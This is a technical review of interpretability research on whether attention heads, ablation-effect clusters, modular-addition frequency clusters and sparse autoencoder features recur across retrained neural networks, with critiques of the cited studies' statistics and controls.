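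Untrained networks would be a misleading baseline here because their heads spread attention fairly evenly and so resemble one another. A rough calculation from the starting weights that Bali and colleagues list for the eight-layer networks gives a similarity of about 0.8 between two untrained heads, higher than the 0.70 for the fifth layer after training. Two heads can therefore have a high cosine similarity just because neither focuses on anything in particular. This may also explain some of the effect of weight decay. Smaller query weights tend to make attention more even, which would raise the similarity between unrelated heads.

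Shuffling the prompts, as Gröger and colleagues do with inputs, could show whether two heads respond similarly to a prompt's content, but not whether they share a positional pattern. Two heads that always attend to the previous token have identical attention matrices on any two prompts of the same length, so they would match perfectly even after the shuffle.

A head's best match in a retrained network can also be compared with its best match among the other heads in its original layer. If the retrained match is no closer, the new network contains a typical head for that layer but not necessarily a counterpart of that particular head. Bali and colleagues measured the average similarity within layers and found that heads differ most in the middle layers. The layers with the highest stability are therefore also those where almost any head would match well. A stability of 0.70 among very different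 heads could be better evidence that particular heads return than a stability of 1.0 among heads that are all alike.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. CKA is not on the same scale as the cosine between attention matrices, and it can be high by chance when the stream has many dimensions and there are few inputs. If each of the 100 prompts gave one random point in a 512-dimensional stream, the simplest version of CKA would average about 0.84. The comparison needs a chance baseline, though it is probably different from 0.84 because real activity is far from random and Bali and colleagues used another version of CKA.

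### Unstable heads can matter

Instability would be a minor problem if the unstable heads contributed little to the model's performance, so Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Within each layer, they then correlated this rise with the head's stability. The correlation tended to be more negative in deeper layers, which means that removing the less stable heads there raised perplexity more than removing others in the same layer.

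The paper's summary states this as a firm finding, but the results section calls the single-layer correlations "small and somewhat noisy". Each correlation covers only 8, 12 or 16 heads from one network. With eight heads, two unrelated quantities have a correlation beyond ±0.7 about 5% of the time. The evidence for the trend is therefore that it recurs across layers and designs, but the paper does not test that recurrence.

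The trend is plausible, because a head that responds to something specific in the text would be harder to match and could matter more than one that spreads its attention evenly or always looks at the first token.

This makes it risky to drop unstable units before clustering. Suppose a researcher keeps only heads with a stability above 0.8 to make the clusters more likely to return after retraining. In the eight-layer network, this could remove much of the fifth layer, including heads that the model depends on. The remaining clusters would look more reproducible because the least reproducible heads were gone. Reporting the remaining heads' share of the total ablation damage would show how much of the model the clusters still cover.

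### Disambiguation heads in nine seeds

Bali and colleagues compared all heads in finished networks. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) followed heads with one behaviour through training. They looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Their main model was Pythia-14M, which has six layers with four heads each.

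To measure how well the model separates the meanings, they checked whether the distance between its internal representations of the word in two sentences matched people's ratings of how related the meanings were. Distances in Pythia-14M explained 15% of the variation in the ratings, and distances in the larger Pythia-410M explained 52%. They then measured how much each head attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In Pythia-14M, head 2 in layer 3 put an average of 76% of its attention on that word.

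This does not show that head 2 specializes in ambiguity, because the deciding word always came just before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott inserted words in between, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 mostly attended to "of". Head 1 in the same layer still attended to "friendly", but it did not handle other sentence types well. They also ablated both heads by setting their query and key weights to zero, so that the content of the text no longer affected where the heads attended. Averaged over training, this removed 21 percentage points more of the model's score than ablating the other two heads in the layer did.

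Pythia's developers released nine more versions of the model with different training seeds, each with 154 checkpoints. Rivière and Trott repeated the attention measurements on all of them. For every seed, attention to the deciding word rose most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, or from about 2 to 4 billion tokens. The score on the meaning task also changed sharply at similar points.

The head's location was only partly consistent across seeds. The head that attended most to the deciding word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. If it were equally likely to be in any of the six layers, it would fall within two neighbouring layers in all nine seeds only about once in 4,000 times, so the depth is not random. But matching heads only within the same layer, as Bali and colleagues did in their main analysis, would often miss the corresponding head in another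 seed. With a five-to-four split between the layers, the head is in different layers in 20 of the 36 pairs of seeds.

Rivière and Trott ablated heads only in the main versions of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. The results across the nine seeds therefore show that an attention pattern returns, but not that removing the head would do the same damage in each network. All nine seeds also share a design and training schedule, which could explain some of the agreement in timing.

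### What one model can support

In an essay, Trott uses a similar example to ask what researchers can conclude from one trained model. Suppose someone finds two heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that link adjectives to nouns, and reports them by number. Nobody should expect the heads with those numbers to do the same job after retraining, so the finding does not generalise if it is stated by head number.

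A broader claim might generalise, but it has to state what the models are supposed to share. Trott suggests five possibilities:

- function, meaning that removing the parts changes behaviour in the same way
- development, meaning that the parts appear at a similar point in training
- position, meaning that they are at a similar depth
- relations, meaning that they connect to each other and to other parts in the same way
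- configuration, meaning that their weights have similar properties.

The disambiguation heads develop at the same time and in roughly the same position, but it is unknown whether they also have the same function in the nine seeds. The main model alone could not have shown which of these properties would recur, and a researcher who had only that model might have reported that the head generally appears in layer 3 in this design.

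In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott tested the idea on a simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token, in four sizes of Pythia with nine seeds each. Seeds of the same size developed these heads at very similar times. Different sizes agreed less closely, with heads in larger models appearing earlier, developing faster and attending more strongly to the previous token. Trott notes that these results measure the heads' attention, not their function.

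An ablation test on one model can support the claim that a module matters in that model. To claim that the design or the task produces such a module, a researcher needs to test retrained networks and say in advance what would count as the same module.

### Attention patterns and damage during training

Heads don't need to be matched across checkpoints of a single model, because each head keeps its position. But a head's function can change during training. In what Rivière and Trott tentatively call "passing the baton", ablating head 1 in layer 3 of Pythia-14M did more damage early in training, while ablating head 2 did more damage later.

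Xu examined the same question in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu identified the heads that had a certain attention pattern at the end of training, then ablated those heads in earlier checkpoints. The controls were again five random sets of heads. Selectivity is a head's attention to its usual target divided by its attention elsewhere, and the threshold was again 30.

| Model | Tokens seen (billions) | Final type of head | Selectivity | z on loss | z on accuracy |
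|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.5 | first-token | 1.0 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| Pythia | 1 | previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia | 2 | first-token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| Pythia | 6 | first-token | 8.7 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| OLMo | 2 | first-token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE | 20 | first-token | 4.6 | +2.4 | −8.4 |
| OLMoE | 419 | first-token | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE | 838 | first-token | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

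After two billion tokens, OLMo's future first-token heads did not yet favour the first token at all, but ablating them already reduced accuracy much more than ablating random heads did. Xu writes in the introduction that the function appears about two billion tokens before the pattern, but the table shows that the heads matter by about two billion tokens into training. The delay between function and pattern is longer than two billion tokens in at least two of the models. Pythia's heads were still far below the threshold four billion tokens later, and OLMoE's had not quite reached it after another 399 billion.

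The reverse happened with Pythia's previous-token heads. After one billion tokens of training, their attention pattern was already strong, but ablating them did not reduce accuracy and did less harm to the loss than ablating random heads. This may be because the heads that use previous-token information, such as induction heads, had not developed yet. This is one checkpoint of one model, so it may not be typical.

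Xu concludes that an attention pattern and a function are different things, and that neither reliably indicates the other. The results show that the pattern is a poor predictor of whether ablating the heads will do damage. They are weaker evidence that a *particular* function exists before its pattern, because accuracy on ordinary text can fall for many reasons, and the heads that later become first-token heads may have had an entirely different function at two billion tokens. Ablating them at both stages and comparing which predictions get worse would help to settle this.

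Xu's standard of proof is also looser here than for clusters, where ablation had to raise the loss more than most of the controls did. In OLMoE from 209 billion tokens onwards, ablating the first-token heads affected the loss about as much as ablating random heads, yet Xu counts them as necessary because accuracy fell. With five controls, the −6.1 for OLMo gives a p-value of about 0.003 by the modified t-test, if the effects follow a bell curve, or 1/6 by ranking it against the controls.

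### From single heads to clusters

The stability of single heads is only a proxy for the stability of clusters, and could overstate or understate it. For example, one network might have one head that copies names and one that copies numbers, while a retrained network has one head that copies from nearby positions and one that copies from distant positions. No head has a close counterpart in the other network, but ablating both heads would stop the copying in either network, so the cluster has returned after retraining.

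Two networks could also have closely matching attention patterns but different clusters of ablation effects. Attention matrices show which positions each head attends to but not what it writes to the residual stream, so heads that can replace one another in one network might not be able to in the other.

No study appears to have clustered the ablation effects of several retrained networks separately and then compared the clusters. The robot study by Lillian and colleagues comes closest. It clustered the effects from five networks together, which can show whether the networks contain similar types of effect, but not whether each network would produce the same clusters by itself.

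Results for other kinds of clusters are mixed. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) examined small networks trained to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock), using a training method that encourages visible modules. The details of the modules varied between seeds, but there was usually an odd number of them, and one pattern of connections between the first two layers kept recurring. Changing the starting weights by only about a millionth considerably altered the later part of the network, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions.

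*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) clustered images by how networks represent them. The images are the same in every run, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between two runs can be computed without any matching. The ARI was low in most layers, and the images in each cluster changed substantially from run to run. Neither study used ablation, but both are reasons not to assume that clusters of ablation effects would return after retraining.

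Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their networks, so other researchers could run the missing test. They would need to avoid matching heads by the same ablation effects they cluster. Heads with similar effects tend to fall in the same cluster, so matching this way would raise the ARI even between networks whose effects form no separate groups. Matching heads on one set of prompts and clustering them on another would reduce the influence of noise, but not of real differences of degree, such as some heads mattering more than others for everything. The researchers would therefore need to keep those differences in the null data and apply the same matching to it.

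## Matching parts by function when a new seed rearranges them

Anyone who clusters the ablation effects of two retrained networks must first decide what counts as the same cluster. Networks that learn modular addition are useful for this question because researchers know in detail what the clusters compute.

### Clusters that add on a circle

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a number called the modulus. With a modulus of 7, as with days of the week, 5 + 4 is 2. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer.

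McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained more than 100,000 networks on this task. In most of them, each first-layer neuron settled on a single frequency f, the number of waves that fit between 0 and the modulus n. Its input is a wave in a plus a wave in b:

input = cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

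The shifts s and t differ from neuron to neuron, and each neuron favours the answer s + t. Neurons with the same frequency form a cluster. Because their shifts vary, the cluster as a whole can favour any answer. Its contribution to the score of answer k is roughly proportional to

cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

which is highest when k is the right answer. A modulus of 7 allows three different frequencies.

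| Distance from right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | 1 and 2 together | 1 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One cluster puts the right answer ahead by only 0.38, any two by 1.60, and all three by 3.50. The three frequencies make the same contributions in a different order, because they differ only in how they label the numbers. Renaming every number x as 2x modulo 7 (5 becomes 3, for example) leaves addition intact and turns a frequency-2 cluster into a frequency-1 cluster. The task therefore gives no reason to prefer one frequency to another.

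McCracken and colleagues compare this method to the Chinese remainder theorem. With a modulus of 6, a frequency-3 cluster separates odd answers from even ones, and a frequency-2 cluster separates answers by their remainder after division by 3. Together, the two remainders identify the answer. With a modulus of 7, no frequency gives exact remainders, but a frequency-2 cluster still favours the right answer and the two answers three steps away from it, a group that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Only the right answer scores highly in every cluster.

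### What changes with the seed

Random initialization largely determines which frequencies a network uses. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete during training until one dominates. The dominant frequency is the one that starts out strongest and has the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights. A new seed therefore usually gives a neuron a different dominant frequency.

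With a modulus of 91 there are 45 possible frequencies. Over 100,000 seeds, McCracken and colleagues found each frequency about 10,000 times, which implies an average of about 4.5 per network. If networks drew their frequencies independently, two networks with four clusters each would share all four frequencies in about one of 149,000 pairs and none in 68% of pairs. The draws are not quite independent, since a network with frequency 2, for example, is less likely to have frequency 1 or 4. But a test requiring identical frequencies would still reject nearly every pair, even though researchers can write down what the clusters do in one line.

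The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. For example, He and colleagues used a wide network with a separate input for every number. With a modulus of 23, its 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports that the frequencies are spread evenly over the neurons. In such networks the same set of frequencies can return with every seed, though in different neurons. McCracken and colleagues found that adding layers, or letting the network learn its own representation of each number, reduces the frequencies to a handful, but they do not know why.

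Whether the clusters "return" therefore depends on how one describes them.

| Claim | Networks with few frequencies | Wide networks with all frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron with a given number has the same frequency | only by chance | only by chance |
| The same frequencies appear | rarely | yes |
| Each cluster has one frequency and favours the right answer | mostly | yes |
| Every neuron has a strongest frequency | yes, even before training | yes, even before training |

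### Descriptions that are too loose

The last claim in the table is useless as a test. Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so sorting neurons by their strongest frequency always produces clusters.

Approximate cosets have a similar problem. McCracken and colleagues define one as a run of numbers separated by equal steps, which can include every number. Their proof that first-layer neurons respond only to approximate cosets applies to any wave, as they acknowledge. It therefore adds no evidence beyond the finding that the neurons follow waves.

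They also count opposite results as support. With a modulus of 91 (7 × 13), networks showed no preference for frequencies that give exact remainders, and they call this strong evidence that networks do the same thing whether or not the modulus is prime. With a modulus of 66, networks did prefer such frequencies, and they call this strong evidence that networks tend to use remainders. These results are weak tests of the theory if it would have been supported either way.

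The fit of the waves is better evidence because it could have failed. A single frequency explained nearly all the variance of most first-layer neurons in the trained networks, whereas the strongest frequency in 91 random numbers would explain only about 10% on average. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with fitted waves, all ten networks per setting kept perfect accuracy over a wide range of training settings. The small number of frequencies is also informative because, in an untrained layer of a thousand neurons, each of the 45 possible frequencies would almost certainly be the strongest for at least one neuron.

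McCracken and colleagues also claim that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, n. They derive a formula in which about ln n random frequencies give the right answer a clear lead half the time. For a modulus of 91, ln n is 4.5, which matches the observed average. But the derivation relies on an approximation they call "quite bad" for some values. They also generally reduced the learning rate and weight decay as the modulus rose, and they acknowledge that training settings can change the number of frequencies.

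### Damaging one cluster at a time

McCracken and colleagues tested the clusters of one network, with a modulus of 91, using noise and ablation. For the noise test, they multiplied every weight attached to a cluster's neurons by e^x, with x drawn from a bell curve around zero. The loss stayed stable even when the standard deviation of x was 0.225, enough to change a typical weight by up to a quarter. They then removed more and more randomly chosen neurons from each cluster.

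Some clusters had only four neurons, and removing all four barely affected accuracy. McCracken and colleagues call these "fine-tuning" neurons. Each mixes several frequencies, here multiples of 7 from 7 to 42. The ablation results include two such clusters, but a list of clusters for the same seed includes only one.

Redundancy may explain why removing these neurons did so little damage. All their frequencies are multiples of 7, so they can respond only to a number's remainder after division by 13. A larger cluster with frequency 35 already responds to that remainder. But McCracken and colleagues don't describe a matched random control, and removing four random neurons might have done just as little damage.

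Accuracy on this task can also miss a large contribution from a cluster. In the example with a modulus of 7, removing one of three clusters cuts the right answer's lead from 3.50 to 1.60, but the network still gets every sum right.

About a quarter of the networks had fine-tuning neurons. If a test weights every cluster equally, two networks would count as different when only one has these neurons, even if removing them barely affects performance. Reporting how much removing each unmatched cluster hurts performance would show whether the difference matters.

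### One algorithm or two?

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) had argued that networks learn qualitatively different algorithms for modular addition, and that small changes in training settings or starting weights can determine which one a network learns. Both algorithms place the two numbers being added, a and b, on a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds their angles, which gives another point on the circle. The "pizza" algorithm adds the two points as vectors, so the results fill a disc.

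McCracken and colleagues respond with a more general description, in which both are ways of carrying out the approximate remainder method. This doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues, since two algorithms can share a general plan but differ in their details.

The same five researchers and two others answer the argument more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They compared whole clusters in 703 networks of four designs, including the two that supposedly learn clocks and pizzas. For each sampled neuron, they recorded which pair of inputs, a and b, activated it most. In both the clock and pizza designs, a was usually close to b, and the distributions of these pairs were almost the same, though still statistically distinguishable. In one example of each design, taken from Zhong and colleagues' own networks, the cluster's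 first-layer inputs formed a disc. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

A third design, which receives a and b separately, produced a doughnut shape (a torus) instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still call the solution universal because a disc is a flattened torus. This weakens the claim, because flattening can turn a torus into many shapes, even a single point. The claim still rules out the clock's circle, which flattening a torus in this way cannot produce. Their evidence covers only modular addition.

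### Comparing two ablations directly

A researcher can remove each of two supposed counterparts and compare the effects on the output, instead of comparing their formulas. Li (2026) did this for single features in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activity of one layer. It learns thousands of directions and reconstructs each activity vector as a sum of them, with mostly zero coefficients. Each direction, together with its coefficients, is a feature. Li ablated a feature by subtracting its term in the sum from the layer's activity and running the later layers on the result.

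Li studied DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that encode images as vectors. For each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders from different seeds but did not retrain the image encoders. The results therefore show how much features depend on the autoencoder's training run, but not whether the same features would appear in a retrained encoder.

Li paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, making the total cosine similarity between paired directions as high as possible. But two features with the same direction can be active on different parts of an image, so Li ablated each one separately and calculated

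error = Σ‖change from match − change from original‖² / Σ‖change from original‖²

with the sums taken over all output vectors and images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match that does nothing has an error of 1, and one that causes an unrelated change of the same size has an error of about 2. If the match causes the same change at half the strength, the error is exactly 0.25. The measure is not symmetric, because swapping the two features in that case raises the error to 1.

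Each setting had 2,560 pairs. A match counts as strong in the table if two cosines exceed 0.7, one between the directions the features add and one between the directions that activate them.

| Setting | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Strong matches | Strong matches that passed | Features that passed in all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 20% | 59% | 8% |
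| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 52% | 79% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 79% | 89% | 58% |

No weak match passed. Even among strong matches in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% failed, so similar directions do not guarantee a pass. The size of the autoencoder also seems to matter. In an earlier trial on layer 11, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features, compared with 70% with 3,072.

Some features return much more reliably than others. If every feature had the same chance of passing in each seed, only 0.02%, 3% and 24% of features would pass in all four, far below the shares in the table.

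### How demanding were the controls?

For one control, Li trained autoencoders whose directions stayed frozen at their random starting values. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed, but this was almost guaranteed. In the layer where Li removes the features, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between their coefficients and r is the ratio of the coefficients' sizes. Whatever the value of r, this cannot be lower than 1 − (cρ)², so an error of 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87. These encoders use vectors of 768 numbers, and the best of 6,144 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature. The error at that layer would then be at least 0.98. The output error can differ, but on the original test images the two errors gave different verdicts for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 trained pairs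 in each setting.

Another control used autoencoders trained on Gaussian data, which are random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the real activity. John and colleagues used the same kind of null model for groups of patients. The Gaussian control is better because the autoencoder can learn directions from the correlations. None of the 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP, and one passed for layer 11 of DINOv2. Li did not run this control for layer 6, where the real pairs had the lowest pass rate. The Gaussian autoencoders also used about four to five times as many features per vector as the real ones, so they differed in more than their training data.

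Li later added a third control, which kept the trained autoencoders but shuffled the matches. None of the 1,536 shuffled pairs in any setting passed. This is also an easy control, since two features picked at random rarely point the same way. Replacing each match with the next most similar feature would be a harder test of whether the matching finds a particular counterpart.

### From features to clusters

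A feature could also fail because the other autoencoder splits it into several. Li tested this by replacing the match with up to eight features, or with a weighted sum of all of them. The weighted sum raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 in layer 6 of DINOv2, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in layer 11, so splitting explains few of the failures. But Li only tried to reproduce the effect of one feature, and a cluster might have a counterpart even if its members do not.

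To test clusters, a researcher could cluster two networks separately, pair the clusters, remove each from its own network and compare the changes in output. Li could compare output vectors directly because both ablations took place in the same encoder. That would not work for two retrained image encoders, which would represent the same image in different coordinates. Two language models with the same vocabulary can be compared because they give probabilities for the same tokens. As with single heads, the researcher should not pair the clusters by the effects being tested. Li avoided this by using directions instead.

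Shuffled matches would be a more demanding control for clusters than for single features. Removing any large cluster might make a language model fall back on common words, so even unrelated clusters could change the output in similar ways. The control should therefore pair each cluster with a wrong match of similar size whose removal does similar damage.

A direct comparison of outputs would still fail to match the modular addition clusters. Removing a frequency-1 cluster from one network and a frequency-2 cluster from another changes the scores in different patterns, and the error is 2, the same as for unrelated effects. If the researcher first renames the numbers so that both clusters have frequency 1, the error falls to 0. With a modulus of 89, such renamings give 44 different patterns, including the original. The researcher would need to specify the renamings in advance and make the same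 44 comparisons for wrongly paired clusters, because the best of 44 comparisons will usually look better than a single comparison.
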